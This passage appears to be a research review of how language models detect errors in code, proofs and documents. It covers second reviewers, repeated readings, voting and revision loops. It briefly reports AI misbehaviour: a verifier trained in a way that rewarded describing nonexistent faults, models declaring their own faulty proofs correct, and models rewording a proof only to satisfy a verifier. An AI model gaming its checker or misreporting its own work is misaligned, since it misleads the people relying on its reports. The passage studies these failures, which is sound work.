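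Recall was lowest in Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), *PROBE*, in which models searched 20 complete codebases as they were on January 1, 2025. *PROBE* measured recall against the 2,457 bugs in those codebases that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest recall, at 20.8%.

| Test | What the model reads | What it has to do | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud | One design of 6–134 lines | Reject it if it is faulty | At least 96.5% for 11 of 12 models |
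| Farrag | One short program | Reject it if it is faulty | About 99% |
| Yang and colleagues | A change of up to 2,000 lines, with access to the codebase | Explain a particular vulnerability | 32.5–78.1% |
| Paina and colleagues | A codebase of up to 200,000 lines, in sections | List the bugs that maintainers later fixed | 5.3–20.8% |

### Dividing the search and defining the target

The codebase experiment also shows how much the size of each search matters. When GPT-5.6 Luna searched each codebase in a single session, it found 0.9% of the listed bugs. It reported only about three bugs per codebase, while maintainers had fixed an average of 123, so recall would have been less than 3% even if every report had matched a listed bug.

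Paina and colleagues then divided the 20 codebases into 740 groups of files and started a new session for each group. Luna's recall rose to 5.8% with a minimal prompt, and to 7.6% when they added background on the project and the relevant connections between files. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by a similar amount. The model still read each file only once, but it produced 740 short lists instead of 20. This fits the earlier evidence that models tend to stop after a certain number of reports. Someone checking a long report could similarly give the model the whole report but ask for the errors in one chapter at a time.

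Most of the remaining gap comes from the choice of target. No more than 8.1% of any model's reports from the divided search matched a bug on the list, but this figure understates precision. A panel of other models tried to demonstrate a sample of the reported bugs by running the code, and judged 84% of the unmatched ones real. A human grader agreed with 93% of the panel's clear verdicts.

The models and the maintainers found different kinds of bugs. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 19% of the models' reports but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers more often fixed one kind of omission, in which a program fails to handle a type of input it should accept. They also fixed more bugs that appear only on certain systems or can only be seen on a screen, which are hard to find by reading the code.

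Recall of 20.8% therefore means that one pass over each file would have warned maintainers of a fifth of the bugs they later fixed. The share of all bugs found is unknown, because the total is unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol made 8,285 reports to reach that recall, so maintainers would also have had thousands of other reports to read. Stronger models and longer reasoning raised recall mainly by producing more reports, and precision hardly changed.

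### False alarms when most work is correct

Half of the designs in the Verilog test were faulty. Precision would be lower at a company whose designs are mostly correct, as the earlier probability model predicts. The table applies the measured error rates to three proportions of faulty designs and shows what share of rejections would be mistaken in each case.

| Faulty items per 100 | Mistaken rejections, Claude Haiku 5.5 (Mahmud) | Mistaken rejections, average of six models (Farrag) | Mistaken rejections, GPT-4.1 (Mahmud) |
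|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 6% | 37% |
| 10 | 14% | 35% | 84% |
| 1 | 64% | 85% | 98% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only two of the 114 correct designs. But if one design in 100 were faulty, nearly two thirds of its rejections would still be wrong. A reviewer would have to examine about three rejected designs to find one with a fault, which may be acceptable for hardware that is expensive to correct later. With GPT-4.1, the reviewer would have to examine about 60, so using the model would hardly narrow the search.

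These calculations assume a constant false-alarm rate. This assumption is reasonable when a model judges each program in a separate session, but less so for a long document, as the Chinese proofreading experiment showed.

Acting on a false alarm can do damage. In Farrag's experiment, 29% of the fixes that the models proposed for programs with no known defect either failed the program's tests or did not run.

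### What planted errors reveal about natural ones

Mahmud made one of the fairest comparisons between planted and natural errors, using 42 designs that each had a correct version and two faulty ones. One faulty version contained a real mistake that a language model had made while writing the design, and the other contained a small planted change, such as a swapped operator. The 12 models together missed 28 of the 504 real mistakes (5.6%) but only nine of the 504 planted ones (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both parts of the test, so a greater tendency to reject designs does not explain the difference. A swapped operator may be easier to notice than a mistake in plausible-looking code written by a model.

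GPT-5's results on documents suggest the same pattern. It found 64% of the planted inconsistencies, but only 12 of 25 inconsistencies that language-processing researchers had later corrected in their own papers. This comparison is weaker because the documents and the kinds of error also differed.

Planted errors are not always easier to find, though, and the way they are planted and screened can raise or lower recall. Xi and colleagues removed the planted errors that a model could find, so their test probably understates how many errors of that general kind GPT-5 would catch.

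Natural errors need screening too. Six of the supposedly faulty Verilog designs behaved correctly and had failed their tests only because of simulator quirks. Before Mahmud removed them, they accounted for half of the apparent misses. When Paina and colleagues checked 100 of the bugs on their list by hand, they rejected 12.

A list of natural errors can also be far from complete. GPT-5 reported 196 possible inconsistencies in 50 language-processing papers. Lovering and colleagues judged 136 of them to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed, though none changed a paper's conclusions.

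## Second reviewers and repeated readings of the same document

If one pass over a document misses many errors, the simplest remedy is to check it again. The same model, a different model or a person can do the second reading, with the document unchanged. Union recall, the share of errors that at least one pass finds, is then the measure that matters. An extra pass can't lower union recall, but it also adds false alarms that someone has to sort through.

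### One model or two

Song compared several kinds of second reviewer on the same texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. It then planted five errors in each text, one from each of five categories, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function. Song had each of the 30 texts reviewed in ten ways, three times per way, for a total of 900 sessions. The reviewers were Claude itself, GPT-5.4 and two versions of Gemini 2.5.

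In the main comparison, each reviewer read the text in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced it. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (57%). Two Claude reviews together found only 64 (43%).

Part of this gap comes from skill rather than a difference in perspective. Claude's three fresh reviews of the full set found 56, 37 and 29 errors. The pair that reached 64 almost certainly included the review that found 56, so the other review added only eight. GPT-5.4 added 29. It found more errors overall, and 45% of them were new, compared with 22% or 28% for the second Claude review, depending on which one it was.

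On the 29 texts with complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing a better second reviewer may therefore help as much as choosing a different one. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 85 errors to 87.

Using a second reviewer also gave the author more reports to check. For each text, reviews by every model averaged just under four reports that matched no planted error. An author who used two reviewers would have seven or eight such reports to check per text, and the reviewers would have found fewer than three planted errors. Some of the unmatched reports may have described real defects that were in the text before the errors were planted. Others came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, as when a model reported that a real software tool did not exist.

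### Errors that both reviewers miss

Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the errors, and both found 35 of the same ones. If they had missed errors independently, they would have found 64% together (37.3% + 42.7% − 37.3% × 42.7%), with about 24 found by both. As with the groups that inspected spreadsheets, this is probably because some errors were hard for everyone to find. Claude's fresh reviews found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the missing functions. When GPT-5.4 also saw the original request, it found 58% of the factual errors and 21% of the missing functions.

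If nobody knew how many errors the texts contained, Pólya's formula would put the total at 56 × 64/35, or about 102. Since the two reviewers had found 85, about 17 would seem to remain, but 65 of the planted errors did. The reviewers' recall would also be overestimated. GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors Claude found, which suggests a recall of 63%, but its true recall was 43%.

The estimate is too low when reviewers share weaknesses, as in the earlier example with easy and hard errors. It is even lower when both reviews come from the same model. The pair of Claude reviews that found 64 errors gives an estimated total of 71 or 77, depending on which second review the pair included.

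The estimate can be much better when the two checkers work in different ways. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, planted one fault in each of 140 small tables of scientific data. A program written from the tables' documentation flagged 92 of them, and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 65 in four readings. Together they flagged 112, almost exactly the number expected if the two checkers were independent. From these counts, Pólya's formula estimates a total of 133 faults, compared with the 140 planted.

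| Checkers and material | Found by each | Found together | Expected if independent | Pólya's estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.4, 30 texts (Song) | 56 and 64 | 85 | 96 | 102 | 150 |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, three reviews each, 12 news articles (Song) | 24 and 33 | 37 | 39 | 40 | 43 |
| Rule-based program and GPT-5.6 Terra, data tables (Dong) | 92 and 65 | 112 | 114 | 133 | 140 |

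The program was better at finding faults that a rule can describe. The model caught some that required comparing columns, and in one case its stated reason was that three atoms whose radii span 135 picometers could not have an average radius of 1.6. The model missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows. The two checkers therefore caught different faults, and using both added few false alarms, since on 140 clean tables the program raised none and the model raised four. But an accurate estimate does not prove that the checkers are independent, because opposite strengths on some faults can cancel out shared weaknesses on others.

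### How far to trust the comparison

Song's experiment is the work of one author, and its scoring may have favored GPT-5.4. The scoring program gave points partly for Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have missed correct reports. Nobody checked its decisions by hand.

Measured recall depends heavily on the scoring method. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Song used the same texts but a matching program that allowed for Korean word endings, and the average recall of a single fresh Claude review was 53% instead of 27%. A poor matching program could also make reviewers appear to share blind spots, because an error with an awkward description would count as missed by both.

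The Claude reviews came from an earlier experiment, and their original output no longer exists. Song left out one set of self-reviews because most of its wording also appeared in the script that created the files. The mixed pair that found 57% was among the best of the possible combinations, which ranged from 45% to 57%. When Song repeated the comparison on public data from another benchmark, the mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more than two reviews by one model, a difference that could be due to chance.

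### Asking the same model again

The simplest way to get a second pass is to send a follow-up message in the same conversation. Song told Claude that it might have missed something and asked it to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned. Recall was 28% on the first pass and 23% on the second, while precision fell from 26% to 21%. The prompt steered Claude away from errors it had already reported, so the lower recall isn't a failure in itself. But in the first run, the two passes together found only 53 errors, while the same first pass combined with a GPT-5.4 review found 77.

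In the corrected figures of Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a second pass in the same conversation had lower recall than the first for all five kinds of error. These figures don't support the paper's suggestion that a second pass shifts attention from some kinds of error to others.

A second review works better in a fresh session, but it also adds many false alarms. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, pooling two fresh Claude reviews raised the share of planted errors found from 53% to 62%, and false alarms from 5.2 to 9.7 per text. The second review added almost ten false alarms for each additional planted error it found, compared with about two per planted error in the first.

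Song attributes this to pressure on the reviewer to report something new once the obvious errors are gone. That can't explain the result for fresh sessions, because the second reviewer did not know about the first review. A simpler explanation is that the second review mostly repeated the real errors and added its own false alarms. Song also appears to have counted a false alarm twice if both reviews raised it, so there were probably fewer distinct ones.

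Giving the second reviewer more information helped little. When Claude could see questions from the first review and answers to them, recall was 61%, with 8.5 false alarms per text. In a pilot, some reviewers began to criticize the answers instead of the text.

### Eight readings of the same program

Dong tested repeated readings on 110 faulty Python programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each program had passed the tests the model could see but failed a hidden set. GPT-5.6 Terra read each program eight times in separate sessions. A single reading flagged 10.7% of the programs on average, and the eight readings together flagged 30.0%. If each reading had had an independent 10.7% chance of flagging each program, the eight together would have flagged about 60%.

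The gains were shrinking, but the eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points. Even eight readings gave a poor estimate of how many faulty programs remained unflagged. Of the 33 programs flagged, 17 were flagged in only one reading, so the jackknife estimate of the total is 33 + 17 × 7/8, or about 48 faulty programs, when there were actually 110.

Over the same eight readings, recall rose by 19 points, and the share of correct programs wrongly flagged rose from about 4.5% to 16.0%. Only about one in ten of the programs that Haiku wrote was faulty in this way, so in 100 such programs, the seven extra readings would catch about two more faulty ones and wrongly flag about ten more correct ones.

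Repeated readings also need some randomness to find more errors. Dong ran Claude Haiku 4.5 as a reviewer at temperature zero, where a model always chooses the most likely next word, and recall rose by only 1.8 points between the first reading and the eighth. Dong did not test Haiku at a higher temperature, so the setting may not be the only reason for the small gain.

Some faults escaped every reader because the readers had no way to know about them. Three models read each of the 110 faulty programs a total of 20 times and missed 57 of them every time. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of the 57, the written specification did not settle what the hidden tests required. A specification might omit, for example, what a program should return for an empty list. In such cases, someone rereading the code can at best raise the question, and the person who wants the program has to answer it.

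### Accepting any report or taking a vote

When a document gets several reviews, someone has to decide whether one report of an error is enough or whether reviewers must agree. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing an error and a 5% chance of raising a particular false alarm, independently of the others. If one report is enough, the three catch the error 66% of the time and raise the false alarm 14% of the time. If two must agree, they raise the false alarm less than 1% of the time but catch the error only 22% of the time, less often than one reviewer alone. Requiring two of the three to agree improves on a single reviewer's recall only for errors that each reviewer is more likely than not to notice.

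Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found the same pattern with proofs from mathematics competitions. Taking a majority vote among repeated checks hardly changed the results, but rejecting a proof if any check found an error improved them steadily as the number of checks grew. GPT-5-mini's score, which balances rejecting faulty proofs against accepting correct ones, rose from 0.78 with one check to 0.87 with twelve, on a scale from zero to one.

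This rule depends on the model raising few false alarms. Huang and colleagues examined proofs that human graders had marked as correct but models had rejected. Of 20 rejected by GPT-5-mini, ten had serious errors that the graders had overlooked, six had minor ones and four had none. With a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of the 20 objections were nonsense.

When reviewers produce a list of errors rather than a verdict, voting can save the author time. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, keeping only the findings reported by at least two of three fresh reviews gave an F1 of 0.39, compared with 0.38 for a single review and 0.26 for two reviews pooled. Requiring all the reviews to agree would leave far fewer findings. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), a test on real code changes, only 27 correct findings appeared in all five reviews by the same model. The researchers instead had a model merge the reviews into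 one report, but false alarms remained the main weakness.

### Ways to divide the work

Repeated readings can each focus on a different part of a document. Huang and colleagues had a model check a whole proof and then, if it found nothing wrong, check each half and each quarter. The model could always see the full proof but had to concentrate on one part at a time. For GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of faulty proofs rejected from about 68% to 84%. The method performed almost as well as twelve readings of the whole proof and cost 1.4 cents per proof instead of 7.1.

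Some of the saving came from stopping as soon as a check found an error. That works for deciding whether to accept or reject a proof, but a person who wants to correct it would have to run all the checks. Dividing by section also helped when searching large codebases for bugs, where every section was read to the end.

Splitting a document can make it harder to notice that distant parts contradict each other. Nguyen and colleagues tested one remedy, a system called OpenAIReview that keeps a running summary as it works through a paper. It found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than a single request to review the paper did. Recall was nearly the same (45.8% and 47.3%) for small changes to equations, which a reader can often detect without checking distant parts of the paper.

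Another option is to give each pass a different kind of error to look for. Dong added one sentence to the reviewer's instructions, telling it to find what the visible tests did not cover. Recall rose by 31 percentage points, a larger gain than seven extra readings had produced, and false alarms rose by 21 points. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) used separate AI judges to look for different kinds of error in the work of AI agents. One judge caught 99% of critical failures, while another made no false reports but missed many failures.

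| Change in checking | Faulty items caught | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| From one reading to eight, GPT-5.6 Terra (Dong) | 10.7% to 30.0% | 4.5% to 16.0% |
| From those eight readings to 20 by three models (Dong) | 30.0% to 48.2% | 16.0% to 36.0% |
| One sentence about what to look for (Dong) | Up 31 points | Up 21 points |
| From one reading of a proof to checks of its parts, GPT-5-mini (Huang and colleagues) | 68% to 84% | 8% to 14% |

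Dividing the proof raised detection the most for each extra false alarm, and some of the flags counted as false alarms were real errors. But competition proofs and Python programs are too different for this comparison to show which method is best in general. Adding models raised detection the least for each extra false alarm. Pooling 20 readings by GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra caught 18 percentage points more of the faulty programs than Terra's eight readings, but flagged 20 points more of the correct ones. Four readings by GPT-6 Astra alone caught 32.7% of the faulty programs and flagged 10.7% of the correct ones, so using a stronger model may be better than adding readings by a weaker one.

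A second model is most useful for errors that come from false information the first model has learned, which rereading doesn't correct. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors by asking models the same quiz questions repeatedly. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many consistent errors as smaller models.

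Less encouragingly, Song cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of tests. Two models can miss the same error even without sharing false information, because both may fail to check the sentence that contains it.

Using many agents doesn't guarantee better results either. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test on astrophysics papers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 41% of the planted errors, while the best single model found about 62%. Another review system, Skepthical, found about 71%.

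### People as second reviewers

When the second reader is a person, seeing the first reader's list of errors can save them work or mislead them. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in machine translations from Chinese to English and from English to German. They later reviewed existing marks, which they could delete, change or add to. Nobody told them whether the marks were their own, a colleague's or a model's.

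| Source of the existing marks | Deleted | Added, as a share of the existing marks |
|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| Another translator | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| A model | 25–29% | 174–202% |

Translators who reviewed their own error marks added three or four times as many as they deleted, so a second look mainly turned up errors they had missed. Translators who reviewed a colleague's marks added more, though some of their additions may reflect a stricter standard. Riley and colleagues had no agreed list of true errors to check the marks against, so they compared separate groups of translators. The groups agreed more after a second look, which suggests that it improved the marks.

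The models in this experiment, based on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, marked far fewer errors than people did. When translators started from the models' lists, they still agreed more with the twice-checked marks and took 2% to 12% less time than when they started from nothing.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with code, using CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review short programs. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They helped by removing false alarms, so the joint reviews had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those of contractors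 working alone.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers that a person had already rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, second reviewers rated only 6% of such answers that low. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first includes only answers where CriticGPT reported a problem.

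A person can filter out false alarms only if they are willing to reject them. Riley and colleagues tested this by adding false marks to some translations. They placed each mark on a phrase that none of three earlier translators had marked, and labeled it a major error. On average, the translators who reviewed these texts left 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. Most translators left few of them unchanged, but one left 79%.

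## Revision loops compared with a single check

A revision loop checks the corrected draft and revises it again if necessary, whereas rereading the original draft can find more errors but can't show whether the corrections will work. Such loops have greatly improved mathematical proofs written by AI. The gains are hard to interpret because a loop usually gives the model more attempts and more computation than a single check. Loops can also damage correct text, and a loop that stops when its verifier finds no more errors will miss any that the verifier can't detect.

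### The steps of a loop

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a loop they built for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. A single language model does all the work, with different prompts for writing and checking:

1. The model writes a solution, then reviews it and tries to improve it.
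2. Acting as the verifier, the model goes through the solution step by step and lists its faults. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification.
3. The model reviews the list and deletes mistaken complaints.
4. The model revises the solution to deal with the remaining faults.
5. The verifier checks the revised solution from the beginning, and the cycle repeats.
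6. The loop accepts a solution that passes five checks out of five, and rejects one that still has critical errors or major gaps after repeated revision.

If the council officer used this loop for the swimming-pool report, the third step should remove the colleague's complaint about the attendance figure, because the figure is correct. Without that step, the officer might replace the correct figure with a wrong one.

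Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a verifier to give proofs the same scores as human experts. The verifier could earn the full reward for giving a faulty proof the right score, even if the faults it described did not exist. The researchers then trained a second model to judge whether reported faults were real, and used its judgments to train the verifier further. On a scale from zero to one, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The second model also supplied the quality ratings, so part of the rise may have come from the verifier learning what that model accepts.

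Loops work better when the check is separate from the writing. Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same answer tended to declare the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe seeing something similar while building Aletheia, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical research. Their model could recognize flaws it had overlooked if it examined the finished solution separately from the reasoning that produced it. They suggest that a long train of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion seem better supported than it is.

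A loop also needs a rule for stopping when no solution passes its check. Aletheia stops when its verifier approves a solution or when it reaches a set number of attempts, and it can report that it has found no solution. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a loop that instead returns the solution with the highest score, even if that score isn't perfect, so users need to see the score as well as the answer.

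### Errors that only a revision can expose

Correcting one defect can expose another that the first was masking, as when a program crashes before it reaches a second fault. Some of this masking is deliberate in Huang and Yang's loop, where the verifier is instructed not to check later steps that rely on a critical error it has found. Repeated checks of the same draft leave those steps unchecked as long as the verifier keeps finding the error, so it first checks them after the model has repaired the error.

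GECToR, a grammar-correction program from 2020, ran several times on its own output because some corrections in a sentence depend on others. In "The two pool is closed", for example, changing "pool" to "pools" makes it clearer that "is" should be "are".

A revision can also replace an approach that cannot work. The swimming-pool report uses a survey of people leaving the pool as evidence of what all residents want. Rewording cannot fix that, so the officer has to drop the claim or survey people who don't use the pool. A colleague who reads the original paragraph five times may find several smaller errors, but that work is wasted once the officer deletes the paragraph. The new paragraph may also have errors that nobody has looked for.

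In mathematics, the equivalent is a new strategy for the proof. Aletheia sends a solution to a reviser if it needs minor fixes (Google DeepMind, 2026), so bigger problems have to be handled in other ways. Huang and Yang run their whole procedure several times from new starting points, so a strategy that fails in one run need not appear in the next.

### Results on mathematical proofs

Huang and Yang's loop solved five of the six Olympiad problems with each of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. They compare this with a test by MathArena, a group that evaluates AI on mathematics contests. In that test, each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and submitted the one it judged best. The submitted solutions scored between 21% and 38%. MathArena also ran the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a contest for university students. The loop scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model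 alone.

Neither comparison held the amount of computation equal, and Huang and Yang give a reason why 32 separate attempts might do badly. Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning in one attempt. It almost always used them all, and a typical Olympiad problem needed more, so starting again 32 times would help little. Because the loop let Gemini continue from an unfinished solution, some of the gain probably came from working longer on one attempt and might have occurred without any list of faults. The loop failed on the sixth problem with all three models.

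Shao and colleagues tested revision more directly by varying how many attempts their model could make. For each of 31 problems considered for the 2024 Olympiad, the model worked on 32 separate proofs, revising each one until it gave the proof a perfect score or reached the limit. The average quality of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight. But the verifier that rated these proofs had also helped to train the model, so some of the rise may reflect proofs that suited the verifier.

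The same model also ran a much larger search, and human experts graded the results. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, making 4,096 checks before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. The experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. They also gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, in which the best human score was 90. Because the search combined revision with many starting proofs and many checks, these scores can't show how much each contributed.

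Feng and colleagues made the closest comparison at equal computation. They compared Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think, which uses the same underlying model but explores several ideas in parallel. Human experts graded both systems' answers to 30 Olympiad-level problems. Aletheia scored 93%, and Deep Think scored lower at every amount of computation tested, including amounts larger than Aletheia used. Extra computation alone therefore can't explain Aletheia's advantage.

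Feng and colleagues also gave Deep Think 13 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved eight of them with about twice as much computation per problem as Aletheia. This comparison favors Aletheia because the researchers chose the 13 problems that Aletheia had solved, which excluded any problem that only Deep Think could solve.

### Separating revision from extra work

An early study of self-correction, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, says that the 2023 study traced many previous reports of success to programs that used the correct answer to decide when to stop. Stopping as soon as an answer is right keeps a program from changing it to a wrong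 one, but in ordinary use the correct answer isn't available.

Mirzaei's own experiment shows that small models still have this problem. It tested models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) on 150 questions from each of two mathematics tests. In one method, Self-Refine, a model criticizes and rewrites its answer three times. Mirzaei compared this with using the same number of tokens for new attempts and taking the most common answer. New attempts did better in all 18 comparisons with methods in which a model inspected its own work. Even at 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a similar method scored 3.6 to 10.1 percentage points lower than taking the most common answer.

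Mirzaei also tested Reflexion, a method in which the model retries only if it labels its own answer wrong. The smallest model labeled its answers to all 300 questions correct, so it never revised any of them. A user who saw only the final answers would not have known this.

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, report large gains from revision with models of similar size, but they gave the loop far more computation. Their method writes eight answers, criticizes and rewrites each one in four rounds, and then takes a vote. On 500 competition problems, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.4%, for a simple vote on eight answers, to 58.0%, but used 104 calls to the model instead of eight. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critiques but kept the rewriting, accuracy was still 55.6%, so most of the gain did not depend on the critiques. Rewriting may have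 helped the model complete unfinished answers or given it more tries.

Accuracy did not improve steadily with more rounds either. The table shows results from a smaller test, in which each problem counts for 2.5 percentage points.

| Rounds of revision before the vote on eight answers | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| 3 | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 42.5% |
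| 5 | 27.5% | 40.0% |

Revision does better relative to new attempts when the model receives outside feedback. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested four models on short programming problems. Each model made either five independent attempts or up to five successive ones, in which it saw the errors from its previous program. Successive attempts did at least as well as independent ones for every model except one with 8 billion parameters, and used fewer tokens for all four. The two conditions used different amounts of randomness, so feedback may not be the only cause of the difference.

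Stronger models also gain more from revision. In a test on translating mathematics into formal code, *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) found that two small specialized models did better with independent attempts, while GPT-5.4 did better with revision. The 2023 finding therefore still holds for the small models that Mirzaei tested, but not for the strongest systems. Aletheia scored 93% on the Olympiad-level problems without tools, and DeepSeekMath-V2 relied only on its own assessments. Models have become more capable since 2023, and their developers have trained them to find faults or made checking a separate step.

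Voting is a strong alternative to revision only when answers are easy to compare. Several attempts at a calculation can produce the same number, but eight versions of the swimming-pool report would all be worded differently, so no version would be the most common. Voting may therefore be a weaker alternative to revision for documents than for mathematics questions with short answers.

### Damage from repeated editing

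Each revision can also damage text that was correct. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this damage over long series of edits. Their test, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 kinds of work, including accounting and music notation. A model makes a change and then reverses it. For example, it splits a list of expenses into separate files by category, then merges them back into one file in date order. If both edits are perfect, the result matches the original. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on ten such pairs of edits, each starting from the previous pair's result. The table shows how much of the original survived for four models.

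| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

A few bad edits caused most of the damage. Pairs of edits that each lowered the score by at least ten points caused about 80% of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such failure in 62% of its series. A program that compared each version with the previous one and flagged large, unexplained losses might therefore prevent much of the damage.

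Many of these edits reorganized a whole document, which is more drastic than most corrections, and nobody checked the result before the next edit. A loop that changes one sentence at a time should do less harm. The type of document also matters, since 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly. Longer documents fared worse. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 had preserved 91% of documents with about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those with about 10,000. Models released since the test probably do better, given how far GPT-5.4 had improved on GPT-4o.

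Even corrections to single words can introduce errors. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used language models to correct speech-recognition transcripts. When simply told to correct the text, the models often introduced more errors than they removed. Fang and colleagues therefore built a small loop in which the model first determines whether a sentence contains an error, then proposes corrections until it is confident in one, and finally checks its reasoning. If that final check fails, the program keeps the original sentence.

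With this loop, GPT-4o reduced the errors in one set of Chinese transcripts from 5.17 to 4.06 per 100 characters. Wrong characters fell by 1.39 per 100, but missing or extra characters rose by 0.28, so the loop added about one error for every five it removed.

### Defects lost between rounds

A reviewer in a revision loop has to keep track of which defects still need work. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this on MCR-Bench, a set of 2,269 real code reviews of two to ten rounds each. People had written and revised the code. The models read the latest changes and the earlier discussion, then reported each defect and whether it was new, still open, resolved or reopened.

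Even when the models identified a defect, they gave its status correctly only 44% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. Their most common mistake was to report a resolved defect as new. About a third of all false alarms occurred because the model failed to match a defect to the right version of the code. Of the misses, 25% occurred because the model forgot an unresolved defect from an earlier round, 15% because it assumed that a partial fix was complete, and 6.5% because it trusted what the programmer had said about the code.

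The table shows F1 scores for three of the models.

| Model | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The models may score lower in later rounds for reasons other than confusion from a long history. The defects that survive several rounds may be harder to find, and if fewer remain, F1 can fall even when recall stays the same. The later figures also come from small samples, since fewer than one review in six went beyond five rounds.

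Starting each check in a fresh session would prevent some of these mistakes, because the verifier would examine the current draft without relying on an old discussion. But the verifier might also repeat a complaint that somebody had already rejected. One solution would be for it to read the new draft without any history, then compare its findings with a written list of earlier defects and rejected complaints.

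### Stopping when the verifier finds nothing

A loop that runs until its verifier finds no errors removes the errors that the verifier can detect and keeps those it can't. Suppose a model working on a hard problem produces a correct proof in 5% of attempts, a proof with a flaw that the verifier never detects in 10%, and a proof with a flaw that the verifier always detects in 85%. If each new attempt has the same chances, the loop will eventually accept a proof from one of the first two groups, and only a third of the accepted proofs will be correct (5 out of 15).

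The same verifier seems much better on an easier problem. If 80% of attempts are correct and 10% have a flaw it can't detect, 89% of accepted proofs are correct. Revising a proof instead of starting again may make accepted proofs less reliable. When the verifier objects to a faulty step, the model may correct the step or just reword it so that the verifier no longer objects, and either change can end the loop.

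Aletheia's results show a similar contrast between easy and hard problems. It returned solutions to 29 of the 30 Olympiad-level problems and scored 96% on those 29. Feng and colleagues then ran it on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open, and its verifier accepted 212 answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these as correct or incorrect, and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but answered a misreading of the question, often a trivial one. Only 13 correctly answered the question Erdős had intended.

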